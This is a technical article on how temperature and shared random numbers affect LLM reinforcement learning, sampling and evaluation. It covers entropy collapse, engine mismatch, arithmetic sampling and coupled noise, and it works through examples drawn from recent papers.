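Temperature affects the share of useful groups by changing p. In the earlier example of a hard question, a higher temperature raised the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, which would raise the share from 0.8% to 3.9%. On an easy question, a higher temperature might lower the success rate from 99% to 97%, which would raise the share from 8% to 22%. The extra signal from the easy question is less valuable, because it mostly teaches the model to avoid mistakes that the higher temperature caused.

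### Entropy collapse

As training goes on, the model's probabilities usually concentrate on fewer tokens. Researchers track this by measuring the average entropy per token. The three-token example from the first section, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.90 nats. In *Internalize the Temperature*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated a model as collapsed when its average fell below 0.08 nats, which is about the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 98.5% and 1.5%. Rollouts from such a model are more alike, so more groups have no signal and the reward improves more slowly.

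The update itself causes the collapse. Raising the score of a token that is already likely sharpens the distribution, while raising the score of an unlikely token spreads it out. For small updates, the change in entropy at one step is approximately:

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log-probability of a token, change in its score)

In the three-token example, adding 0.1 to the first token's score lowers the entropy by about 0.02, and adding it to the third token's score raises the entropy by about 0.01. Correct rollouts consist mostly of tokens that already had a high probability, so rewarding these rollouts usually sharpens the distribution. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) used this formula to predict whether entropy would rise or fall between saved versions of a model, and the predictions were right in 42 of 44 cases.

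Some of the tokens that disappear are useful. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that GRPO suppresses rare uses of words like "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. When they added a bonus for high entropy, training collapsed even sooner and irrelevant tokens such as "cost" and "fine" became more likely. They got better results by discarding the least plausible tokens with a min-p filter and protecting only the remaining rare ones. With this method, Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 60.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.7 points more than with the best earlier method they tested.

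The simplest way to restore variety is to raise the rollout temperature. When two tokens have probabilities of 98.5% and 1.5%, a temperature of 1.2 doubles the rarer token's probability to 3%, while 0.6 cuts it to 0.1%. But a higher temperature makes irrelevant tokens more likely as well as useful ones, just as the entropy bonus did. It also leaves the model's own scores unchanged, so further training can widen the gaps between them until they cancel the effect of the higher temperature.

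### Experiments with rollout temperature

In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems with GRPO, sampling eight responses per problem. In the table, accuracy is averaged over six benchmarks and pass@8 over three of them.

| Rollout temperature | 1.7B accuracy | 1.7B pass@8 | 4B accuracy | 4B pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
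| Untrained model | 13.2% | 49.9% | 22.4% | 59.6% |
| 0.6 | 27.7% | 57.7% | 37.6% | 68.0% |
| 1.0 | 28.9% | 56.1% | 38.5% | 68.4% |
| 1.2 | 29.4% | 59.6% | 39.6% | 68.2% |
| Falling from 1.2 to 0.1 within each rollout | 29.4% | 59.7% | 39.7% | 68.8% |
| Learned, one per rollout | 28.3% | 59.4% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Learned, token by token | 30.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 73.5% |

Among the fixed temperatures, 1.2 gave the best accuracy for both models, but it beat 0.6 by only about two points, while training as a whole added about 15. The comparison is also flawed because Zhou and colleagues tested each model with the same temperature method they had used to train it, so the table doesn't separate the effect of training at a temperature from the effect of answering at it.

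The token-by-token method adds a small network that reads the model's internal state, decides whether to change the temperature, and picks a new value between 0.6 and 1.5. Training rewards these choices the same way it rewards the tokens. The network learned to use higher temperatures on harder problems and around words like "assume" and "consider", and lower ones during calculations. The method lengthened the 1.7B model's training by about 13%. With the 4B model, it beat the next best method by 4.3 points in pass@8. That lead comes from two of 30 AIME problems, two of 40 problems from another contest and six of 500 from MATH-500. A repeat of the experiment could easily produce a smaller lead.

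#### Cooling within a rollout

The falling schedule comes from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Calm*. They argue that early tokens set the direction of an answer and later ones fill in details, so variety is most useful at the start. In one of their tests, majority votes were more accurate when the sampled answers branched off early than when they branched off late. They set the temperature of token number t to:

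T = max(2.2 − e^(t/d), floor)

Within each answer, the temperature starts at 1.2 and falls with each token, faster when d is small. The value of d starts at 25 and increases by 5 after each training step. The temperature therefore reaches its floor of 0.1 after about 19 tokens at the start of training and about 3,700 tokens after 1,000 steps. This means that nearly all of a long answer is close to greedy early in training.

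In their tests on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, this schedule generally gave a higher pass@16 than fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2. But the best temperature floor depended on the model, so they used 0.1 for the two smaller models and 0.8 for the 7B model, which tended to give plausible but incorrect solutions at very low temperatures. Zhou and colleagues found that the schedule beat a fixed temperature of 1.2 by less than 0.1 points of accuracy, so a well-chosen fixed temperature may do about as well.

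#### Raising the temperature after a collapse

Yang, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO until their entropy collapsed, then raised the rollout temperature to 1.2 and continued training. The 4B model averaged 30.9% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 29.4% under standard DAPO, and the 8B model averaged 35.9%, compared with 34.3%.

They did slightly better by changing the model instead of the sampler. They trained each collapsed model to reproduce, at T = 1, the probabilities it would have had at T = 1.2, and then continued ordinary training. This gave 31.5% and 36.6%. All these tests used the same sampling settings, so the differences come from training, but they are small given that three of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

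#### When temperature can't prevent collapse

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B model on programming problems, rewarding it for certainty instead of checking its answers. They used four measures of certainty and rollout temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Accuracy rose and then fell under every measure at all three temperatures. In most runs, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer, and in the others they grew to the token limit. Final accuracy was 0.8 to 1.8 points lower at temperature 1.2 than at temperature 0.8.

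Training rewarded low entropy itself, so a higher temperature could at most delay the collapse. When trained with GRPO and real test cases, the same model kept its entropy and wrote responses of more than 5,000 tokens. The experiment is therefore evidence against rewarding certainty, but it doesn't show that rollout temperature is useless when a checker marks the answers.

### Entropy and accuracy can move separately

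Yu, Li and Wu argue that high entropy is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for good results. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, including GRPO and DAPO, sampling eight rollouts per prompt at T = 1.0. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its greedy accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 48.6% to 61.0% for the 3B model and from 36.0% to 71.0% for the 7B model, close to GRPO's 63.8% and 71.8%. KL-Cov, which kept more entropy late in training, had the best average accuracy over five benchmarks at 7B but one of the worst at 3B.

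The exact rankings are unreliable because each algorithm was run only once per model and some of the benchmarks are small. But GTPO's gain of 35 points with almost no entropy is far too large to be luck.

Entropy can be misleading. Suppose that, on a given problem, a model uses each of two correct methods 25% of the time and gives each of ten wrong answers 5% of the time. The entropy over these twelve outcomes is 2.19 nats.

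| After training | Correct | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct methods at 50% each | 100% | 0.69 nats |
| One correct method at 85%, ten wrong answers at 1.5% each | 85% | 0.77 nats |

The second outcome has higher entropy, but it is less accurate and has lost one of the methods, and all its remaining variety comes from mistakes. Yu, Li and Wu found signs of this in real models. All 12 trained models had higher entropy per token in wrong rollouts than in correct ones. This was still true when they compared wrong and correct rollouts for the same questions, although for two models the difference was small enough to be chance.

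A fall in average entropy may mean that the model is making fewer errors, using more uniform wording or losing correct methods. Only the last is clearly harmful, but average entropy doesn't show which of these is happening.

### Whether training narrows what repeated sampling can solve

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts. Yu, Li and Wu cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues that supports the second view. Yue and colleagues found that training mostly helps models find solutions in fewer attempts, and can reduce the number of problems they solve when allowed many attempts.

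Both effects can happen in the same model. For example, training might raise the success rate on an easier problem from 10% to 80% but lower it on a harder one from 2% to 0.5%.

| Attempts | Average pass@k before training | Average pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 8 | 36% | 52% |
| 64 | 86% | 64% |

Recent results fit this pattern only in part. Zhou and colleagues, as well as Yang, Yu and colleagues, report that training improved every average with eight attempts. Yu, Li and Wu tested six algorithms on MATH-500 with 64 attempts and found mixed results. The untrained 3B model solved 92.8% of problems. Four algorithms raised this slightly, and two lowered it. The untrained 7B model solved 94.8%. One algorithm matched this, and four lowered it by 0.8 to 5.2 points. They report no figure for the sixth, which broke down during training.

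GTPO had the largest losses, 7.2 points for the 3B model and 5.2 for the 7B model. This suggests that very low entropy can worsen results over many attempts even when it barely affects a single greedy answer. Yu, Li and Wu also estimated how many different correct methods each model still used. Every trained model had lost some variety, keeping between 84% and almost 100%, and models that kept more tended to have a higher pass@64. Each comparison covers only five or six models, so the link is tentative.

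MATH-500 is a poor test of whether training adds new abilities, because the untrained models already solved 93% to 95% of its problems with 64 attempts. A fall in pass@64 also doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability, because training sharpens the probabilities and the same temperature then gives less variety. A fairer comparison would use each model's best temperature for 64 attempts and check the reasoning to exclude lucky guesses.

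### When two programs compute different probabilities

Reinforcement learning systems usually generate rollouts with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute updates with a separate training engine. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average gap of 0.0008 nats per token for a standard vLLM setup.

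Even a small gap between the training and inference engines' probabilities can bias training. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers. The training engine gives each a probability of 40%, but the inference engine produces the first 42% of the time and the second 38%. Training then reinforces the first answer more often, although it is no better. The system copies the updated weights back to the inference engine, so the bias carries over into the next batch of rollouts and can build up.

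The gap tends to be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks a token passes through, and that can greatly change its probability.

The standard correction multiplies each token's update by a weight, which is the token's probability in the training engine divided by its probability in the inference engine. This removes the bias in the choice of each token, given the text before it, but a few tokens can get very large weights and make the updates erratic. Most systems therefore cap the weights, which brings back some bias. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a fixed cap mostly affects unlikely tokens. If the two engines' log-odds for a token differ by 0.5, the weight is about 1.58 for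 a token with a probability of 10%, but only 1.006 for one with a probability of 99%. They use a stricter cap for likely tokens, which gave the best average accuracy on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

#### Different temperatures

Sampling at one temperature and computing updates at another can create a much larger gap than rounding does. In the three-token example, suppose the training engine uses T = 1.

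| Token | Training engine | Sampled at T = 0.5 | Weight | Sampled at T = 1.2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 1.07 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.53 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.02 | 4.60 | 0.13 | 0.79 |

The gap at this step is about 0.09 nats for T = 0.5 and 0.005 nats for T = 1.2, compared with the average of 0.0008 for vLLM. The average gap over a real rollout would be smaller than in this example, because temperature barely changes the probabilities of tokens that are almost certain.

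One solution is to compute the updates at the temperature used for sampling. Zhou and colleagues store the temperature of every token and apply it again during training. This removes the gap, but training then optimises the model's behaviour at that temperature, which users may not choose. The alternative is to keep the training engine at T = 1 and correct for the gap with capped weights. Yang, Yang and colleagues found that this correction mattered most for the worst of 16 answers, while pass@16 was often good without it.

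Truncating the rollouts, for example with top-p, causes a similar problem unless the training engine applies the same truncation. The simplest setup is therefore to use a temperature of 1 and no truncation in both engines.

### Training without a numerical gap

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) built an inference engine called VeXact to find out how much damage rounding differences do on their own. VeXact computes the same token probabilities as the training engine, down to the last bit. This requires running the same model code in both engines and using batch-invariant kernels, which are low-level routines whose results don't depend on what else is being processed.

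The main comparison was between two runs that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch. One run generated its rollouts with vLLM and the other with VeXact. The vLLM run improved at first, but after step 280 its validation reward on AIME 2024 problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.534.

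A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, gave a similar result with GRPO. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch and limits how far each token's probability can move from its old value. Either the training engine or vLLM can compute the old value, and training with vLLM failed in both cases. When the training engine recomputed the old probabilities, training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and later collapsed to almost zero. When the old probabilities came from vLLM, reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, reward stayed near 0.93, and training was also stable with two other seeds.

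VeXact removed a bias without removing exploration, because it made the computed probabilities exact but still draws tokens at random. Rollouts for the same prompt can therefore differ, which GRPO needs to learn from them. This supports the earlier point that repeatable computation and varied output are compatible. The experiment compared rewards and training stability, not the variety of solutions, so it doesn't show whether VeXact also helped the model explore.

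Exact computation may not be necessary in practice. On the 1.7B model, capping token weights while discarding rollouts with a large total gap gave results close to those of VeXact. But identifying the settings that worked relied on the comparison with VeXact, and discarding rollouts can waste useful signal.

It is hard to say how large a gap is safe. Yu, Wang and colleagues found that two reinforcement learning methods broke down at about 12 and 60 times the gap of their standard engine. In the VeXact experiments, the gap from an ordinary engine was enough to ruin training. The models, algorithms and training lengths differed, so a threshold from one setup can't be relied on in another.

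### What to watch during a run

For a new run, a rollout temperature of 1.0 in both engines is a sensible start, and 1.2 is worth testing if groups lose their variety. These measurements help show what is going wrong:

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Groups without signal, split into all right and all wrong | Either share keeps rising | Prompts are too easy or too hard, or rollouts have become too similar |
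| Entropy, separately for correct and wrong rollouts | Entropy in correct rollouts falls while reward stalls | The model may be losing correct methods |
| Response length, and share of responses with a readable final answer | Sudden change in either | The model's output is breaking down |
| Gap between the engines' log-probabilities, average and largest | Either one grows | Rounding, temperature or truncation differs between engines |
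| Pass@1 and pass@64 on problems not used in training | Pass@1 rises while pass@64 falls | Training is narrowing what the model can solve |

Some common measurements reveal problems too late. In the GRPO run that recomputed the old probabilities, the usual estimate of how far each update moves the model stayed almost normal for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. That estimate used only the training engine's probabilities, so it couldn't show how they differed from the inference engine's. Measuring that difference requires the probabilities the sampler used after temperature and truncation.

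Training can also break down suddenly. One of Yu, Li and Wu's 7B models fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH-500 within 400 steps. Meanwhile, its responses grew to the token limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95% to 1%. Almost every rollout was then wrong, so most groups provided no training signal and the model could not recover through further training.

Regular checkpoints (saved copies of the model) are therefore important. Jin and colleagues switched from one of their certainty rewards to GRPO with real test cases at different points in training. The model reached 15.1% accuracy when GRPO started from step 50, but only 12.0% when it started from step 105, after the collapse. The difference was smaller for the other certainty rewards.

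If the cause of a decline is unclear, two short runs from the last healthy checkpoint can help identify it. The first keeps the temperature the same and corrects the gap between engines. The second only raises the temperature to 1.2 in both engines. If only the first run recovers, the problem is probably numerical, and more randomness won't fix it.

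## Sharing or coordinating random numbers between samples

The votes, attempts and rollouts discussed so far used unrelated random numbers. Linking those numbers doesn't change the model's probability of producing any single output, but it can greatly change what a set of outputs contains. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each of ten attempts. If all ten use the same random numbers, they are identical, so the chance that at least one is right stays at 10%. Independent numbers raise it to 65%. Numbers chosen to make the attempts differ could raise it further, reaching 100% if every set of ten contained exactly one success.

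### How much spreading can help

The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is kp, and it can't exceed 1. Therefore:

pass@k ≤ min(1, kp)

This limit applies to every way of linking the attempts, provided that each attempt on its own still follows the model's distribution.

| Success rate p | Attempts k | Identical draws | Independent draws | Upper limit |
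|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.996% | 1% |
| 10% | 2 | 10% | 19% | 20% |
| 10% | 10 | 10% | 65% | 100% |
| 10% | 50 | 10% | 99.5% | 100% |

The gap between coordinated and independent attempts is widest when k is about 1/p. When kp is small, independent attempts almost never succeed twice on the same problem, so coordination has few redundant successes to remove, and when kp is large, at least one independent attempt almost always succeeds anyway.

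By the same arithmetic, if each attempt at a hard problem has a small chance p of succeeding, a 50% chance of at least one success takes about 0.69/p independent attempts or 0.5/p perfectly spread ones, which is 28% fewer. The reduction is 61% for a 90% chance, but only 5% for a 10% chance.

### Arithmetic sampling

*Arithmetic Sampling* (Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2022) described a way to spread outputs while still generating them in parallel. It uses one uniform random number for the whole output, whereas ordinary inverse-CDF sampling draws a new one for every token.

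Take the three-token example again, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and suppose the number is 0.70.

1. As before, 0.70 picks the second token, whose interval runs from 0.6 to 0.9.
2. The sampler stretches that interval to the full range from 0 to 1. The number was a third of the way through it, so the new number is (0.70 − 0.60) / 0.30 = 0.33.
3. The model computes probabilities for the next token. If they happen to be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 again, 0.33 picks the first token, and the next number is 0.33 / 0.6 = 0.56.

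The sampler repeats this until the output ends. On the original scale, the text "second token, first token" covers the interval from 0.60 to 0.78, and the length of that interval, 0.18, is the text's probability. Every possible output has its own interval with a length equal to its probability, so a uniform random number picks each output with the same probability as ordinary sampling.

To get k outputs, the sampler spaces k numbers evenly between 0 and 1, shifts them all by one random amount, and subtracts 1 from any that pass 1. With four outputs and a shift of 0.12, the numbers are 0.12, 0.37, 0.62 and 0.87, so two outputs begin with the first token and two with the second. The random shift makes each number equally likely to land anywhere in the range, so each output on its own is an exact sample from the model, even though the set is more varied than independent sampling would produce.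 Without the shift, a single number fixed at 0.5 would return a 60% option every time.

In this example, the third token begins one of the four outputs in 40% of sets and never begins more than one. With independent draws, it begins at least one output in 34% of sets. More generally, no output with a probability below 1/k can appear twice in a set of k.

A standard 64-bit floating-point number holds about 53 binary digits, and each rescaling uses up some of them. A long chain of thought needs hundreds, so the sampler has to add fresh random digits along the way. Adding them doesn't reduce the spread, which depends only on the leading digits.

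### Tests on short puzzles

The most direct evidence that spreading saves attempts comes from Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *QuasiMoTTo*. They tested four kinds of puzzle at T = 1.0 with top-p 0.95:

| Task | What the model writes | Model | Longest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | A sum that reaches a target from given numbers | Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base | 32 tokens |
| Maze | A list of moves from start to exit | Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base | 32 tokens |
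| Sudoku | A completed grid | Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base | 280 tokens |
| 1D-ARC | A row of numbers, following a rule inferred from examples | Qwen3.5-2B-Base | 280 tokens |

The smaller model could hardly do its three tasks at first, so they fine-tuned it on 50,000 correct examples.

They compared independent draws with three kinds of linked draws. The lattice method uses the equally spaced numbers described above. The stratified method divides the range from 0 to 1 into k equal parts and draws one number at random from each. The Sobol method uses a separate number for each token position and spreads the outputs at every position instead of once for the whole output.

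The lattice method had a higher pass@k than independent sampling on all four tasks and at every k. It reached the same accuracy with 25% to 47% fewer samples, and its results were often close to the upper limit. The other two methods also saved samples, but not as many.

For some of these tasks, the near-perfect result follows from the even spacing of the numbers. A proper Sudoku has one solution, and if the model can write it in only one way, the correct output corresponds to a single interval of length p. The probability that at least one of k numbers spaced 1/k apart lands in that interval is exactly min(1, kp), so the lattice reaches the limit. The Countdown and Maze results are more informative because those puzzles can have several correct outputs in different parts of the range.

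The lattice has no such guarantee when correct outputs are scattered, and it can do worse than independent sampling. The stratified method never has a higher chance of total failure than independent sampling. Its chance of total failure is the product of the failure chances in the k parts. For a given average failure chance, that product is largest when all the parts are equally likely to fail, and it then equals the chance of total failure under independent sampling. The stratified method is therefore safer for an untested task, although it saved less on these puzzles.

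#### Which statistics still work

Any average over the outputs is still correct in expectation, because each output follows the model's distribution. The average is also often less noisy. In translation experiments, Vilnis and colleagues cut the variance of their estimates of average quality by more than half.

Statistics that assume independent samples can be wrong for coordinated ones. The pass@k estimator described earlier counts every group of k attempts, but most groups taken from a lattice are not evenly spaced. If two of eight attempts are correct, the usual estimator gives a pass@4 of 79% regardless of their positions. A valid estimate uses only the two evenly spaced groups, which are attempts 1, 3, 5 and 7 and attempts 2, 4, 6 and 8. That estimate is 100% if the correct attempts are neighbours, because each group contains one, and 50% if they are two places apart, because both are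 in the same group.

Li and colleagues prove that averaging over such groups produces an unbiased result, and give similar rules for the other two methods. The usual error bars and the vote-lead test from the section on voting also fail for linked samples. The simplest fix is to repeat the whole set several times with new random shifts and treat each set as one observation.

#### Half the training steps

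Li and colleagues also trained the 0.8B model on Maze and Sudoku with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt. With linked rollouts, the model reached the same single-attempt accuracy in half as many training steps. Fewer prompts had the same reward for all eight rollouts, so more prompts contributed to each update.

They chose problems on which this effect should be large. Before training, they ran the model on each problem 32 times and kept only those it solved at least once but in no more than an eighth of attempts. At a success rate of one in eight, 34% of independent groups contain no correct rollout, while ideal spreading gives every group at least one. At one in 32, 78% of independent groups and 75% of ideally spread groups contain no correct rollout, so spreading helps little. On problems that the model solves about half the time, independent groups almost always have mixed rewards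 already.

Linked rollouts also bias the update. The theory behind GRPO's group average assumes that rollouts are independent. Suppose a model is right half the time, and two linked rollouts always include exactly one correct answer. If each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the other's, the correct one gets an advantage of 1. With independent rollouts, a correct rollout's advantage would average 0.5. The average update is therefore twice as large as it should be. In this simple case only the size is wrong, but with several kinds of correct answer the direction can change too.

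Li and colleagues tried to correct the bias by reweighting pairs of rollouts. This failed for the lattice because the lattice can never produce some of the pairs that independent sampling can. They left the bias in and describe its effect as negligible. The bias may matter more than they suggest, because stratified draws gave better training results than the lattice despite lower pass@k, and they suspect that the lattice's larger bias is the reason. Their error bars reflect differences between test questions and don't show how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

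### Why long chains of thought may gain less

Evenly spaced numbers are 1/k apart, so two outputs can share an opening only if that opening has a probability of at least 1/k. A choice between two equally likely tokens halves the probability of the text, which uses one bit of randomness. After about log₂ k bits (4 for 16 outputs, about 10 for 1,000), all k outputs have separated, and the spacing no longer controls how they continue.

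The three-token example has an entropy of 0.90 nats, or 1.3 bits. If every token had this entropy, 16 outputs would separate after about three tokens and 1,000 outputs after about eight. Real text has many nearly certain tokens, so outputs take longer to separate, but they still usually do so early in a chain of thought thousands of tokens long.

Those early choices may affect only the wording. Suppose a model starts with one of 16 equally likely stock phrases, then chooses a method regardless of the phrase. Only one method works, and the model picks it 10% of the time.

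| Draws for 16 attempts | Chance that at least one uses the right method |
|---|---|
| Independent | 81% |
| Stratified | 81% |
| Lattice | 10% |
| Upper limit | 100% |

The stratified method gives 16 different phrases but no more variety in methods than independent sampling. The lattice does far worse. Each of its numbers falls at the same point within its phrase's interval, so all 16 numbers are equal after rescaling and all 16 attempts use the same method. This extreme result is improbable because real openings are never exactly equally likely, but it shows that attempts can be worded differently and still follow identical reasoning.

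The puzzles avoid this problem because their outputs contain little besides the answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of thought would need a definition of spread based on meaning. One untested option is to have the model name its method in the first few words, so that the early choices concern strategy. Another is to change the order of tokens along the range from 0 to 1. *Quasi-Random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models* (Amballa, Parashar and colleagues, 2024) used a random order and suggests that placing tokens with similar meanings together might make outputs more varied.

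#### Earlier results on voting

Amballa and colleagues compared arithmetic sampling with independent sampling for votes over 40 chains of thought. Arithmetic sampling raised accuracy on GSM8K by 4.75 percentage points for Gemma-7B and 3.25 points for Llama-2-7B. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the gains were 0.1 and 1.05 points.

Linking the chains can only reduce the luck in the vote count. Each answer's expected share of the votes stays the same. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40%, one wrong answer has 35%, and the rest is scattered among other answers. With 40 independent votes, the right answer gets more votes than that wrong answer about 64% of the time. With perfect spreading, the count would be 16 to 14 every time, so the right answer would always win, or always lose if the two probabilities were swapped.

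Spreading can therefore help a vote only on close questions where the right answer is slightly ahead. A 40-chain vote already gives a stable result on most other questions, and the spacing controls only roughly the first five bits of each chain. The GSM8K gains are surprisingly large given these limits. Both models are old, so this result needs repeating with a current reasoning model before anyone relies on it.

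### Reusing noise for consistent answers

Linked random numbers can also make outputs more alike. *Waste Not, Want Not* (de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore, 2025) aims to make a model give similar replies to differently worded versions of a question. A fixed seed guarantees the same reply only for the same prompt, but the Gumbel noise used to sample that reply can be reused for a similar prompt.

If two prompts give token i probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, and the sampler uses the same Gumbel noise for both, the chance that both replies get token k is:

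1 / (1 + Σ max(pᵢ/pₖ, qᵢ/qₖ)), summed over all tokens i other than k

Suppose one wording gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Summing the formula over the three tokens gives an 89% chance that the two replies agree, compared with 43% under independent noise.

If the noise is tied to a position in the text, one extra word in one reply means that matching words after it get different noise in the two replies. De Mijolla and colleagues solved this by tying the noise to each token in the vocabulary. A token keeps its noise until the sampler picks it, and then gets a new value from a list that all the replies share.

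Keeping the old noise unchanged would bias later picks, because a token that has just lost probably had a low noise value. The alarm-clock analogy from the first section shows how to correct for this. With this kind of clock, when the first one rings, the time left on each of the others has the same distribution as a new clock's waiting time. The sampler therefore subtracts the time that has passed and uses the remainder for the next token, so each reply still follows the model's distribution exactly.

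They tested 300 questions and a rewording of each at T = 1. A separate model scored the similarity in meaning between each pair of replies:

| Model | Independent noise | Shared by position | Shared by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 86.3 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 72.0 | 78.6 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3 (base) | 71.2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

The gains were only about two points for the two chat models, which were already fairly consistent. Lowering the temperature also makes replies more alike, but it had to fall by about half to match the effect of sharing noise. Greedy decoding gave the most consistent replies but changed the distribution.

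Shared noise also affected style across different questions. When Mistral answered 20 programming questions with the same noise, two randomly chosen replies either both started directly with code or both didn't 73% of the time, compared with 50% with independent noise. A service that used one set of noise for everybody would therefore give all its users similarly phrased replies, and identical answers to identical prompts. Choosing new noise for each user or conversation would keep replies consistent within that user's chats or that conversation, but varied across users.

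### Comparing two models

Shared noise can also make a comparison between two models less noisy. Running both models with the same seed gives them the same luck, so a difference in their scores is more likely to come from the models. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, express the benefit for scores A and B as:

variance of (A − B) with shared noise = variance with independent noise − 2 × covariance of A and B

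The covariance here comes from the shared noise. Suppose two models answer a true-or-false question correctly 60% and 62% of the time. If their answers are drawn independently, the difference between their scores on one draw has a variance of 0.476. With shared noise, the better model is right whenever the weaker one is, and the variance falls to 0.020. Estimating the difference to the same precision therefore takes about 1/24 as many samples.

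Sharing noise saves fewer samples with real models. In a comparison of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice computer science questions, it reduced the number of samples needed for the same error by 40%. The saving reached 75% for more similar models, such as compressed versions of the same model, but was almost nothing for very different ones. Both models must also use the same vocabulary, because the noise is tied to particular tokens.

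Sharing random numbers helps less with long answers, because one different token changes the context for everything that follows. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, compared a 1.5B model with three versions of itself from later in training, on answers of up to 768 tokens. Sharing noise token by token reduced the standard error to between 0.83 and 0.88 times its value with independent noise. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so reaching the same precision would need about 23% to 32% fewer samples.

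Linking whole answers worked better, reducing the standard error to between 0.72 and 0.77 of its value under independent sampling. The sampler reuses an answer from the original model if the later model gives it at least as high a probability. If the later model's probability is lower, say 70% of the original, the sampler reuses the answer 70% of the time and otherwise draws a replacement from the answers that are more probable under the later model than under the original. This preserves both models' answer distributions and makes exact matches as common as possible. Matching answers also need no scoring if the goal is only to find the difference between the models, because their scores cancel. Together, the lower standard error and reduced scoring roughly halved the work of generating and scoring answers at one level of precision, compared with independent sampling.

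#### Win rates can change

Sharing noise doesn't change the expected difference between two average scores, but it can change win rates, because similar models tie more often. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, each with one preferred reply and one other possible reply:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply, first prompt | 40% | 48% | 50% |
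| Preferred reply, second prompt | 100% | 90% | 89% |
| Average win rate, independent noise | 15.5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Average win rate, shared noise | 5.3% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Model 3 ranks first with independent noise, and Model 1 ranks first with shared noise. Model 1 gives the preferred reply most often, at 70%. The rankings differ because ties aren't counted. The difference between wins and losses is the same with both kinds of noise here, so counting a tie as half a win would make the rankings match. This may not work when replies can have more than two levels of quality.

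The effect also appeared in a test with 500 real user questions and GPT-4o as the judge. An 8B Llama model and its 8-bit version had nearly equal win rates with independent noise (38.6% and 38.3%), but the original was clearly ahead with shared noise (36.7% and 35.6%), so a leaderboard should not mix win rates from the two methods.

### Sharing the environment's luck in agent training

An agent's success also depends on chance events outside the model, such as tool failures. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, tested whether reinforcement learning works better when all rollouts in a group face the same failures. The model's own sampling stayed independent across rollouts. The simulator tied each failure to a specific event, such as the second attempt to look up a particular order, so rollouts could act in a different sequence and still face the same failures.

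Sharing random numbers between samples is meant to keep training from rewarding luck. Suppose a faulty grader rejects 10% of correct results. In a group of eight correct rollouts, independent grading errors make the rewards differ 57% of the time, and GRPO then penalises correct behaviour. If the grader uses the same random draw for the whole group, the rewards stay equal and there is no misleading update.

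Sakib trained Qwen3.5-2B on simulated office tasks, with three pairs of runs for tool failures and three for grading errors. Sharing counted as a success only if it raised the average success rate over training by at least 3 points and produced a gain in every pair. Sakib set this rule before all but one of the runs.

Neither test met it. The average gain was 3.7 points under tool failures, where one pair showed a slight loss, and 0.3 points under grading errors. Final success under tool failures was more encouraging, at 66.8% with shared failures and 61.8% without. It was higher with sharing in all three pairs, but the gains ranged from 1 to 10 points, so the average is uncertain.

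In separate measurements at eight checkpoints, sharing reduced the noise in the updates by 21% to 30% for grading errors and 40% to 63% for tool failures. But Sakib gives a small worked example in which sharing reduces the noise in reward differences by 9% and more than doubles the noise in the update, because one grading error can erase the signal from a whole group.

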